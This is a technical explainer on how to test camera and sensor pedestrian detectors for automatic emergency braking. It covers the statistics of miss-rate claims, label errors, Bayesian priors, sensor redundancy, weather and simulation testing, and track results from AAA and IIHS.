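| People labelling the car's own images | Large test sets | They omit people whom the images barely show, and cannot measure distance directly |
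| Extra sensors on the car, such as lidar | Checking distances | They share many of the camera's blind spots |
| Satellite receivers carried by pedestrians | Track tests | Buildings disturb the signal, and a backpack changes the person's appearance |
| Drones or cameras on buildings | People hidden from the car | Trees and bridges block the view, and clocks may disagree |
| A majority vote among several sensors | Long drives without manual labels | The vote is wrong when most of the sensors miss the same person |

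Timing errors can be as serious as measurement errors. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves 0.7 metres in 50 milliseconds, so if the drone's clock is off by that much, the resulting position error can exceed the distance error the requirement allows.

Labelling rules also determine which objects a detector is tested on. nuScenes labels an object only if at least one lidar or radar point falls on it, so a detector is not penalised for missing a pedestrian whom neither sensor registered.

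An automatic braking system that uses only a camera is easier to check than a driverless taxi, which often already carries the best sensors available. The braking system's maker can put a good lidar on its test cars and compare distances, but would still need a drone or a roadside camera to record people stepping out from behind vans. Reference data produced by a vote among sensors could cover far more driving than people can label, but Hoss and colleagues knew of no demonstration of this on real vehicle data.

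### When 1% of the labels are wrong

Suppose a test has 10,000 labelled encounters, but 100 of the labels are on posters or shop dummies. A perfect detector reports nobody there, and the raw score counts 100 misses, or 1%. If *e* is the share of false labels, *m* is the true miss rate, and the detector correctly ignores every falsely labelled object, then

raw miss rate = e + (1 − e) · m

A detector that misses 1 real person in 1,000 has a raw miss rate of 1.10%. One that misses 1 in 10,000, and so meets the braking car's target, has a raw miss rate of 1.01%, so a tenfold reduction in missed people lowers the score by only 0.09 percentage points.

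Subtracting the label errors works only if the maker knows the share of false labels very precisely. If the raw miss rate is 1.1% and the share of false labels is between 0.8% and 1.2%, the formula gives a true miss rate between below zero and 0.3%.

Missing labels can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose 10,000 people crossed the road and the annotators overlooked 100, mostly people in dark clothing. The detector misses 80 of those 100 and 20 of the other 9,900. Its miss rate measured against the labels is 20 in 9,900, or about 0.2%, but its true miss rate is 1%. If a detector found the overlooked people, up to 100 correct detections would be counted as false alarms.

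The maker can have people review every disagreement between the detector and the labels. In the example with posters, the detector that misses 1 in 1,000 produces about 110 apparent misses, which reviewers could check in a day, removing the false labels. At a target of one in 10,000, it also matters if the annotators and the detector both overlooked even a few of the same people in the test set. To find them, the maker needs an independent source, such as lidar or a roadside camera, on a random sample of the drives.

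## Calculating how much testing a claim needs

A detector can pass a test by luck, even when every label is correct. If its true miss rate is 1 in 5,000, it has a 37% chance of no misses in 5,000 encounters. The number of test encounters a maker needs depends on the miss rate it wants to claim and the risk of being misled it will accept.

### The zero-failure rule

Let *p* be the miss rate that the maker wants to stay below. If the true rate is *p* and the encounters are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The maker wants this chance to be 5% at most:

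(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. For the braking car's illustrative target of one missed encounter in 10,000, the maker needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss.

At 95% confidence, a detector worse than the target would pass the test at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that a detector that passes has a 95% probability of meeting the target, because that probability also depends on what the team had reason to believe before the test.

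If the detector misses someone, the maker can still support the claim with a larger test. For *k* misses, *n* must be large enough that a detector exactly at the target rate would miss *k* people or fewer only 5% of the time. The last column gives the chance of passing for a detector that misses 1 person in 50,000, one-fifth of the target rate.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance that the better detector passes |
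|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 75% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 87% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 93% |
| 10 | 169,600 | over 99% |

The zero-miss test needs the fewest encounters, but it rejects this good detector almost half the time. A maker that can run 77,500 encounters should probably plan from the start for a test that allows three misses.

A team has to choose the row before testing begins. Suppose it starts with 30,000 encounters and moves down one row after each miss, for up to three misses. A detector exactly at the target rate would then pass about 11% of the time, more than the 5% allowed, so the claim would no longer have 95% confidence.

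### Effective sample size

The rule applies to independent trials, so frames from the same encounter count as one trial. A test of 30,000 frames, with ten frames per encounter, contains only 3,000 trials and at best supports a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 encounters.

Encounters can also depend on one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons why software failures cluster. Inputs usually change gradually, so a system that receives inputs it handles badly tends to keep receiving them for a while. A failure can also corrupt the software's internal state and make another failure more likely.

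For the braking car, the place is a likely cause of clustering. Suppose a team records 30,000 encounters at 300 crossings, 100 at each. If glare from a shop window hides pedestrians at one crossing, it will probably hide many of them. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of encounters per crossing, and ρ is the correlation between results at the same crossing. If ρ is 0.05, the 30,000 encounters are equivalent to about 5,000 independent ones, and a test with no misses supports a claimed miss rate of only about 1 in 1,700. If the team records ten encounters at each of 3,000 crossings instead, the effective number rises to about 20,700, so visiting more crossings is much better than staying longer at each.

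The team cannot estimate ρ from a test without misses, because there are no misses to cluster. They can estimate it imperfectly from an earlier version's misses, or from a quantity that varies from one encounter to the next, such as the distance at which the detector first confirms the pedestrian.

### Weighting results by exposure

The braking car's target covers only encounters in which the car needs to brake, so a test recorded in everyday traffic will contain too many easy cases. The figures below are invented. Each condition's contribution to the weighted rate is its share of dangerous encounters multiplied by its miss rate.

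| Condition | Encounters tested | Misses | Share of dangerous encounters | Contribution, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 90,000 | 1 | 50% | 0.06 |
| Low light, dry | 8,000 | 1 | 35% | 0.44 |
| Low light, rain | 2,000 | 2 | 15% | 1.50 |
| Total | 100,000 | 4 | 100% | 2.0 |

Without weighting, the detector's estimated miss rate is 0.4 people per 10,000, with an upper 95% confidence limit of about 0.9. That is below the target of 1, so the detector passes. With weighting, the estimate is 2 per 10,000, twice the target.

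The weighted estimate is also less certain, because two misses in the rain account for three-quarters of it. Even if the true miss rate were the same in all conditions, this test would be only as precise as one with about 34,000 encounters in the proportions found in use. The maker would learn more by moving some of the daylight testing to rainy evenings. The maker can also weight test cases chosen for their difficulty in the same way, if it knows how common they are in use.

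That information is often hard to get. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, adjusts its human crash benchmark to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It would also like to adjust for time of day, since human crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Makers of braking systems have a similar problem, because accident records leave out most encounters that ended without a collision.

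### Wheelchair users at night

A good overall result is weak evidence of good performance on a small group. If 0.5% of encounters involve wheelchair users and 5% are in poor light, independently of each other, a test of 30,000 encounters should include seven or eight with wheelchair users in poor light. If the system misses none in eight such encounters, the maker can claim only that its miss rate for this group is below 31%.

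Testing this group alone against the target of 1 in 10,000 would require 30,000 such encounters, and finding that many in traffic would take about 120 million encounters of all kinds. A maker could instead stage 300 such encounters and claim a miss rate below 1 in 100. The safety case should state this much weaker claim separately from the overall figure.

Testing many groups separately also makes a good detector more likely to fail. If each test allows up to three misses, a detector whose miss rate is one-fifth of the limit in each of ten groups would pass all ten tests only 47% of the time. The maker should decide before testing what it will do if the detector narrowly fails in one group.

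### Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles

The best-known calculation of this kind is for whole vehicles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the zero-failure rule gives 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

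Showing an improvement takes much longer. If the cars really have 20% fewer deaths per mile, a test with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 11 billion miles. A test with only a 50% chance of detecting it needs 5 billion. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind use a normal approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, but this has little effect here. Kalra and Paddock would expect about 43 deaths in 5 billion miles, and at that number the approximation is only a few per cent off. Their figure of 275 million miles doesn't use the approximation.

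Claims about less severe events need far fewer test miles because those events are more common. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a claim about reported injuries needs 3.9 million miles without a failure, and a claim about reported crashes needs 1.6 million.

None of these figures is a test requirement for a pedestrian detector. A road death can result from another driver's mistake, worn tyres or poor planning, and most missed detections don't kill anyone, because the driver brakes or the pedestrian steps back. A car could therefore travel millions of miles without a death even if its detector regularly missed people. Its maker can measure the miss rate without waiting for deaths.

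Distance driven is also a poor measure of how much an emergency braking system has been tested. If each car needs the function once in ten years, as assumed earlier, 30,000 such encounters take 300,000 car-years. At 12,000 km a year, that is 3.6 billion km. The maker has to stage dangerous encounters, or count ordinary ones at the same distances and show that the detector performs equally well in both kinds.

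### Fleet mileage and crash comparisons

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance. But those miles included at least one death. *Data*, an Arizona news report, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The RAND benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so with one death the same claim needs about 435 million miles, and more if there were others.

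Injury crashes are frequent enough for a useful comparison. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. It counts seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, against an expected 93. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, since the 95% interval for a count of seven runs from about 3 to 14. Even with fewer miles, 56.7 million, the company study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a narrow interval of 87% to 99%.

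The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. Self-driving companies must report minor bumps that most drivers would never mention to the police, so the researchers counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported. These made up 22% of 736 crashes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, its rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

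Road type explains some of the gap in severity. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, reports that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. A larger share of Waymo's crashes also happened in the dark, which could indicate a weakness in perception or that robotaxis do more of their driving at night.

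These results are good for Waymo's whole system, which combines lidar, radar and cameras with cautious driving. They are poor evidence about any single detector, because crash data doesn't include pedestrians the car failed to detect but didn't hit. They also don't transfer to a camera-only braking system in another company's car.

### Crediting evidence from before the test

Bayesian methods take account of what the maker knew before the test, which the zero-failure rule leaves out. The team states a prior, a probability distribution describing what it believes about the miss rate beforehand, and updates it with the test results. A December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that this approach is more realistic than RAND's, because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions that support some confidence in its safety.

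A full prior requires a probability for every possible miss rate, which few teams can justify. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for less. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some goal ε, which is stricter than the rate *p* to be claimed. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, then uses whichever prior fits that statement and gives the least favourable result. Without failures, this prior puts probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest at *p*. For 95% confidence, the number of trials needed is approximately

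n = ln[19 · (1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

where 19 is the odds corresponding to 95%. For whole vehicles, Zhao and colleagues set the goal at a hundredth of the human death rate. An assessor who is 90% confident that the vehicle meets it needs 69 million miles without a death to claim that the vehicle is as safe as human drivers. One who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

Applied to the braking car's target, the same formula gives these numbers of encounters without a miss:

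| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Goal of 1 miss in a million | Goal of 1 miss in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51,900 | 102,800 |
| 50% | 29,700 | 58,900 |
| 90% | 7,500 | 14,900 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row shows the main objection to the method. A team that starts out 95% confident needs no testing, because it has assumed its conclusion. Stating 90% confidence at the start removes three-quarters of the testing, and an assessor cannot easily tell whether that figure is justified or optimistic.

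The amount of testing needed depends on the prior, even among supposedly neutral ones. With no misses, a flat prior requires about 30,000 encounters, while Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to rates near zero, requires about 19,200. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes this extra weight and concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less real-world driving. It adds that statisticians still disagree about whether Bayesian methods reduce the problem of deciding during a test when to stop.

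Zhao and colleagues would base the prior mainly on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify conventionally, and on the record of similar systems. This is reasonable for a taxi with an independent emergency stop, but harder to justify for a camera whose only safety function is the neural network under test. The method also requires much more testing once failures occur. After 43 deaths, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 79 billion miles to claim a rate of 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 6.4 billion under a flat prior.

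After a network is retrained, the assessor must decide how much the old evidence still counts. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a reliability claim only if it used the same version of the software. Zhao and colleagues let evidence from the old version count in part. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% confident, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. A maker that retrains often should therefore gather evidence that each version is at least as good as the last.

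Prior evidence deserves some credit when it could have turned out badly, such as a series of track tests that the detector might have failed. The maker should publish the number of encounters required under a sceptical prior as well as under its own, so that reviewers can see how much of the claim depends on the test.

### When more successes lower confidence

Salako and Zhao extended the conservative method to assessors who doubt that trials are independent. In one example, the assessor wants to claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, which is also the braking car's target, and is 75% confident before testing that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000. Successful tests raise the assessor's confidence in the claim at first, but after enough of them it starts to fall.

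A longer test without a miss can lower confidence in a detector if the test might not be reaching the difficult cases. In a simplified calculation, suppose the assessor starts by giving 75% probability to a good detector that misses 1 person in 100,000, 24% to a bad one that misses 1 in 10,000 independently, and 1% to a bad one whose misses cluster in difficult cases that the test never reaches. After 30,000 encounters without a miss, the probability that the detector is good is 96%. It falls to 79% after 300,000 and to 0.3% after a million. Even a good detector should have missed about ten people by then, so by far the most likely explanation is that the test wasn't reaching the difficult cases.

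The collapse comes partly from the pessimistic prior, which rules out a detector much better than 1 in 100,000. But a surprisingly clean result can also be a sign of flawed testing. Salako and Zhao mention tests that are unrepresentatively easy and faulty checks that miss failures. A team that gets such a result should look for both problems before reporting it, starting with people whom both the annotators and the detector may have overlooked.

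### Two sensors and shared misses

The maker of the braking car might add a radar and argue that two moderately good sensors together make an excellent system. If each sensor misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and either one can trigger the brakes, the car fails only when both miss the same person. If the misses are independent, that happens once in a million encounters.

Reliability engineers allow for dependence with a factor β, the share of each channel's failures that have a common cause and affect both. If each channel's miss rate is *q*, then

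P(both miss) = βq + (1 − β)²q²

| Share of misses in common (β) | Rate at which both sensors miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 2,000 |

Even at 1%, shared misses make up about nine-tenths of the total, so reducing either sensor's independent misses would hardly help. At 10%, shared misses use up the braking car's whole allowance.

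Sensors with different weaknesses can still fail together. Darkness affects a camera much more than a radar, but a parked van can hide a child from both, and heavy rain can degrade both. If both channels use learned models, engineers may also have trained them on the same labels, with the same people missing from them. The value of β therefore depends on the sensors, models and ODD, and a maker cannot safely reuse a value from another vehicle.

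The maker can measure β by looking at the encounters in which the camera missed someone and checking how often the radar missed the same person. By the zero-failure rule, showing with 95% confidence that β is below 1% takes about 300 camera misses, with the radar detecting the person every time. At one camera miss per 1,000 encounters, that requires 300,000 encounters. Showing that β is below 10% takes 30 misses and therefore 30,000 encounters, no fewer than the maker would need to test the two sensors together against the target.

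The second sensor also affects false alarms. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car makes nearly all the needless stops that each sensor would cause alone. If both must agree, the car avoids most of those stops, but it fails to brake whenever either sensor misses someone, which happens in up to 2 encounters in 1,000.

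## Testing rare and degraded conditions on data, in simulation and on a track

Random sampling finds few rare dangers. Suppose the sun is low and directly behind the pedestrian in one encounter in 100,000, and the car's detector misses half of these pedestrians. A team sampling encounters at random would need about 600,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such miss. If the team instead staged ten encounters with the sun in that position, and the results were independent, it would have a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one. But the staged encounters wouldn't show how often the sun is in that position on real streets.

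Engineers can look for such cases in recorded data, in a simulator or on a test track. They usually start with recorded data, because changing an image takes almost no effort.

### Artificial fog, rain and glare

Software can add bad weather to a clear recording. The usual model for fog mixes each pixel's colour with the colour of the fog:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

Here J is the original colour, A is the colour of the fog, *d* is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. With β = 0.03 per metre (a visibility of about 100 metres), a pedestrian 31 metres away keeps 39% of her contrast. The braking car's ODD table has no row for fog, so its maker would first have to decide whether the car should work in fog.

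Fog, rain and snow also affect lidar by weakening the returning light, producing false returns and thinning out the point cloud, according to *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026). *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) simulates each kind of weather in both camera and lidar data. The simulated fog removes lidar points depending on their distance, the rain removes points at random and shifts others slightly, and the snow adds false points. To simulate night, the researchers darken the camera image but leave the lidar data unchanged, since a lidar supplies its own light. Because the corruptions are partly random, they test each trained network on three separately generated versions of the corrupted data.

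Many studies use KITTI-C, a version of the KITTI dataset with 27 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) follows the usual procedure of training on clean data, testing on corrupted data and averaging the precision over the five levels. KITTI's development set has 3,769 frames, according to *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026), so applying all 27 corruptions at all five levels can produce about half a million test frames without new labels. However, these frames show the same 3,769 scenes, which come from a set that developers also use for tuning.

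*Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) trained several camera-lidar detectors on clean nuScenes data, then tested them on corrupted data. All of them lost significantly more accuracy when the lidar data were corrupted than when the images were. This suggests that the detectors relied mainly on lidar, but it doesn't show that a camera-only car copes well with bad weather. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) cites earlier work in which the performance of camera-based detectors dropped sharply in fog, snow, low light and motion blur.

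Averaging over severity levels can hide a sudden drop in performance. A detector that misses 2%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 58% of pedestrians at the five levels has the same 14% average as one that misses 14% at every level. The maker needs to know the severity level at which this drop begins. It also needs to relate the levels to real weather, because "level 3 rain" is a software setting, while the car's ODD limits rain to 7.6 mm per hour.

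Artificial rain also leaves out much of what happens on a wet street, such as drops collecting on the windscreen, headlights reflecting off the road, and people putting up hoods and umbrellas. Corruption tests are useful for rejecting weak detectors early, but a detector that passes them still has to be tested in real rain.

### Recordings made in real bad weather

Real recordings include all of these effects, but they usually differ from dry-weather recordings in more than the weather. For example, a detector might find 98% of pedestrians within 20 metres and 80% of those farther away, whether or not it is raining. If 80% of the pedestrians in the dry recordings are within that distance but only 40% of those in the rainy ones are, recall will be 94% in the dry recordings and 87% in the rainy ones, entirely because of the difference in distance.

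*Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) is about how other differences between recordings can be mistaken for effects of the weather in lidar detection. The most direct remedy is to drive the same route with the same camera in clear and bad weather, then compare pedestrians at similar distances and with similar amounts hidden. The public ACDC dataset pairs its images of adverse conditions with corresponding images for this kind of comparison. Matching can't remove every difference, because people walk faster and dress differently in the rain, but these differences belong in the test if they also occur in use.

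### Objects missing from the training data

A detector trained on a fixed list of classes has no correct label for a mattress lying in the road. An anomaly segmentation model marks the pixels or lidar points that belong to something outside the classes it learned.

Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, built a dataset for this task with lidar, surround cameras and labels for individual points. They believe it is the first public dataset of its kind for road anomalies in 3D. It contains sequences rather than single scans, so a tester can see how close the car gets to an object before a model detects it. They adapted several existing 3D models to the task and found the task difficult. *DriveOSS* (2026) has since added another dataset and benchmark.

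Real anomalies are expensive to record, so *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) inserts computer models of objects into real lidar scans. Its detector learns what each known class typically looks like and can mark points that fit none of them, without having seen any anomalies in training. Inserted objects cost less and come with exact labels, but a model may learn to recognise signs of the insertion, such as points that are too regular, and then do worse on real anomalies such as a mattress.

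False alarms are a serious problem because nearly every point in a scan is ordinary. For example, if 50 of a scan's 100,000 points fall on an unfamiliar object such as a mattress, a model that marks 95% of unfamiliar points and wrongly marks 1% of ordinary ones will mark about 48 points correctly and 1,000 wrongly. A car that braked for every marked point would brake almost constantly, so such a model is more useful for choosing which recordings people should examine.

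These datasets also cover only part of what the braking car needs. Its maker is mainly concerned with people who look unusual, such as someone carrying a large sheet of cardboard, and a test with mattresses and tyres doesn't include them.

### Changes that should make no difference

A metamorphic test compares a detector's outputs on two versions of the same input, so it doesn't need labels. The one-pixel shift described earlier is an example. For a detector that draws boxes, the boxes should move with the image:

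D(g(I)) = g(D(I))

If *g* mirrors the image, for instance, the detector *D* should return the same boxes in mirrored positions.

A team might run the detector on 100,000 unlabelled frames and again on slightly darker copies. If a pedestrian appears in only one of the two outputs for 400 frames, the detector made at least one error on each of those frames. The team can find these errors without paying an annotator, but the comparison doesn't reveal people the detector missed in both versions.

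The change also must not alter the correct answer. Making an image 10% darker should not hide a pedestrian, but making it 90% darker might, and the detector would then be right to report nobody. Some useful rules work in only one direction. If a detector finds a woman 30 metres away, it should still find her at 20 metres in the same light, but a detector that finds her at 20 metres need not find her at 30.

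### Searching for failures

A search uses the result of each test to choose the next one. For the braking car, engineers could describe a simulated scene with a few numbers, such as the brightness of the street lamps, the colour of the pedestrian's coat, her walking speed and the angle of the sun. They run the scene and record the detector's highest confidence that she is there. An optimiser then adjusts the numbers to lower that confidence and reruns the scene, repeating both steps until the confidence falls below the detection threshold.

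This can find a failure in a few hundred runs that random testing would miss in a million. The scene it finds may be unrealistic, such as a matt-black figure crossing at 30 km/h under a broken lamp, so someone has to check whether it could occur. If it could, one confirmed failure is enough to show that the danger exists.

The number of misses a search finds doesn't measure how often the danger occurs. If a search produces 300 misses in 1,000 runs, the 30% reflects how the optimiser chose its scenes. The same 300 misses could come from a kind of glare that occurs in a town every clear evening or once in ten years. They may also be 300 variations on one scene, because many search methods stay close to the first weakness they find. A search that finds no misses doesn't prove the system is safe either, since it may have started in the wrong place or varied the wrong things.

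A team can estimate a rate if it draws scenes at random from a known distribution, even a deliberately skewed one. This is importance sampling, which uses the weighting by exposure described earlier. Suppose low sun accounts for 0.1% of dangerous encounters but half of 1,000 test runs, and the detector misses 25 of the 500 pedestrians in low sun and none of the others. The raw miss rate is 2.5%, but low sun contributes only 0.001 × 5%, or 1 miss in 20,000 dangerous encounters, which is half of the braking car's allowance. The other 500 runs support only a miss rate below 0.6%, so they are far too few to show that the rest of the allowance is enough.

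### How a simulator produces camera images

Some simulators give the braking software a ready-made list of objects, which is useful for testing the brakes but bypasses the detector. A simulator must produce images to test perception.

One method is computer graphics. Artists or software build the street and the people in it as 3D models and assign a material to each surface. Software then calculates how light from the sun, lamps and headlights reaches the camera, and a camera model adds lens distortion, exposure, noise and colour processing. Engineers can change anything in such a scene and know exactly where each person is.

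Another way to simulate a street is to reconstruct it from recordings. In Gaussian splatting, for example, software represents the street as many soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until images rendered from them match the recorded frames. It can then render the street from new positions, so the images still match the car's position if it brakes earlier than it did in the recording. The images look real because they come from real ones, but they get worse as the virtual camera moves away from the recorded path. It is also hard to turn a sunny recording into a convincing night scene.

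### When a simulator flatters a detector

A simulator overstates a detector's performance if its pedestrians are easier to find than real ones. Clean outlines, a spotless windscreen and uniform lighting can all cause this, as can a small collection of pedestrian models. If engineers use the same twenty figures for training and testing, the detector may only have learned to recognise those figures, which is a form of the leakage between datasets described earlier.

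Simulation can also make a detector look worse than it is. A network trained on real images may miss a simulated woman because her skin and clothes have an unnatural texture, although it would have found a real woman in the same place. The team then wastes time on a problem that doesn't exist. Overestimating the detector is more dangerous because it hides real misses.

Engineers can measure the gap by recreating real track runs in the simulator and comparing the results run by run. The figures below are invented.

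| | Detected in simulation | Missed in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Detected on the track** | 180 | 4 |
| **Missed on the track** | 12 | 4 |

The detector missed 16 pedestrians on the track, and the simulator reproduced only four of those misses, although track and simulator results agree in 184 of the 200 runs (92%). A team that relied on the simulator would overlook three-quarters of the failures it was looking for. Judging the simulator by how real its images look would not reveal this, because a person and a network may rely on different details.

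In *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification*, Anctil, Khastgir and colleagues similarly used track tests to develop a procedure for qualifying simulators. They based their approach on the ODD and the purpose of the test, and checked it against results from Transport Canada's test centre.

### ISO/PAS 34506 and its three levels

Anctil and Khastgir went on to lead the work on ISO/PAS 34506:2026, which covers the qualification of virtual test environments for automated driving. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported its publication on 5 November 2026 and described it as the first international standard of its kind. The specification has three levels of qualification. The last column shows what each level might involve for a simulator that tests the braking car's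 detector.

| Level | What an assessor examines | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The simulation environment's results | Paired track and simulator runs, including the misses |
| Development process | How its developers built it | Records of every change to the rain model, and tests after each one |
| Use | How a team applies it | Proof that the team ran only scenes for which the simulator had been checked |

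It makes sense to test on data, in simulation and on a track, because a good score in one can be worthless without the others. For example, a simulator may reproduce a detector's daylight misses very well, but a team that uses it for wet streets at night has no evidence that the results are accurate.

According to Highways News, the standard can support the simulation evidence that makers submit under UN Regulation No. 185, but it doesn't replace the regulation's requirements. A June 2026 proposal to UNECE would also require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. The braking car is outside the standard's main subject because a person drives it, but its maker could follow the same steps. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, which contributed to the standard, hopes it will expand to cover the latest simulation methods.

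### What happens in a track test

A track test uses the real car, camera and brakes. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), from the American motoring association AAA, describes a typical run. A driver approaches at 40 km/h while a robotic platform carries an adult dummy with moving limbs across the road at 5 km/h. Satellite positioning synchronises the car and platform so that, if the car does not brake, the middle of its bumper hits the dummy.

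The driver keeps a steady foot on the accelerator until the car gives a warning, then releases the pedal within half a second without braking or steering. A run doesn't count if the car's speed is off by more than 1.6 km/h or its position by more than 30 centimetres in the last five seconds. AAA made at least five valid runs in each condition.

It tested four cars at night on low beams, without street lighting, and compared them with 2019 versions of the same models. The older cars hit the dummy in all 16 runs. The newer ones avoided it in 12 of 20, but results varied widely by model. The Toyota Camry avoided the dummy in all five runs and the Chevrolet Malibu in only one.

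By the calculation used earlier for tests without a failure, five successes support only a claim that the Camry fails in fewer than 45% of such encounters. The runs are also nearly identical, so even fifty would provide little evidence of how the car would perform with a child, a wet road or a different coat. A track test is much better at finding a serious weakness than at showing that a miss rate is low.

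The test procedure can also affect the result. In daylight, the Tesla Model 3 warned the driver in all five runs with the dummy in ordinary clothes but never applied its emergency brakes. It avoided the dummy in three of those runs because the car slows itself when the driver releases the accelerator. A driver who had kept pressing the pedal might have had a different result.

### Tests by Euro NCAP, IIHS and regulators

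Euro NCAP (2024), the European programme that rates new cars for buyers, includes pedestrian, cyclist and motorcyclist scenarios in its draft 2026 protocol. Carmakers predict their cars' results in advance, and the laboratory can then check those predictions on the track. For night tests in towns, Euro NCAP (2025) bases its lighting conditions on an analysis of accident locations and refers to the European road lighting standard.

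The US insurers' institute, IIHS, tests cars in complete darkness on a covered track. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* describes a study in which IIHS tested eight small SUVs, once each with high beams and once with low beams.

Regulators use fewer scenarios because a car must pass them to go on sale. In the United States, NHTSA proposed in 2023 requiring cars to stop for pedestrians from up to 37 mph (60 km/h) and to detect pedestrians in the dark, according to IIHS's *Proposed AEB regulation is an important step for safety*. In *Automatic Braking Systems and Blind Spot as Examples for New Approaches*, Seiniger argues that approving such systems with a small set of precisely defined tests is a problem because the requirements then apply to only a few operating points and the prescribed situations usually occur only on an ideal test track.

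### The IIHS experiment with reflective clothing

Automatic emergency braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, but IIHS found no such benefit on unlit roads at night. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested whether street lighting or more visible clothing would help. They used three small 2023 SUVs (a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester). All three had at least one forward camera, and two also had radar.

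Each car approached at 40 km/h while an adult dummy crossed from the near or far side of the road. The crossing was unlit, lit to 10 lux, or lit to the 20 lux that US federal guidance recommends. The dummy wore one of four outfits: black clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white clothes. Such strips help human drivers recognise a person's movement. The two sides, three light levels and four outfits gave 24 conditions on low beams. Kidd and Spivey added two on high beams, with the dummy in black and no street lighting.

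They did up to three runs in each condition and ended the test early if the car clearly failed to respond or stopped almost completely twice in a row. The table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), shows how much each car slowed on average before reaching the dummy. 100% means the car avoided a collision.

| Car | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White | Black, high beams |
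|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% | – |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% | – |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% | 68% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% | – |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% | – |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% | – |
| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |

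The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 runs. The Honda hit it in 84% of its runs, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2% (one run). Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the dummy in reflective strips, even at 20 lux, where both braked for the same dummy in plain black. More light didn't always help, as the Honda slowed less for white clothes at 20 lux than at 10.

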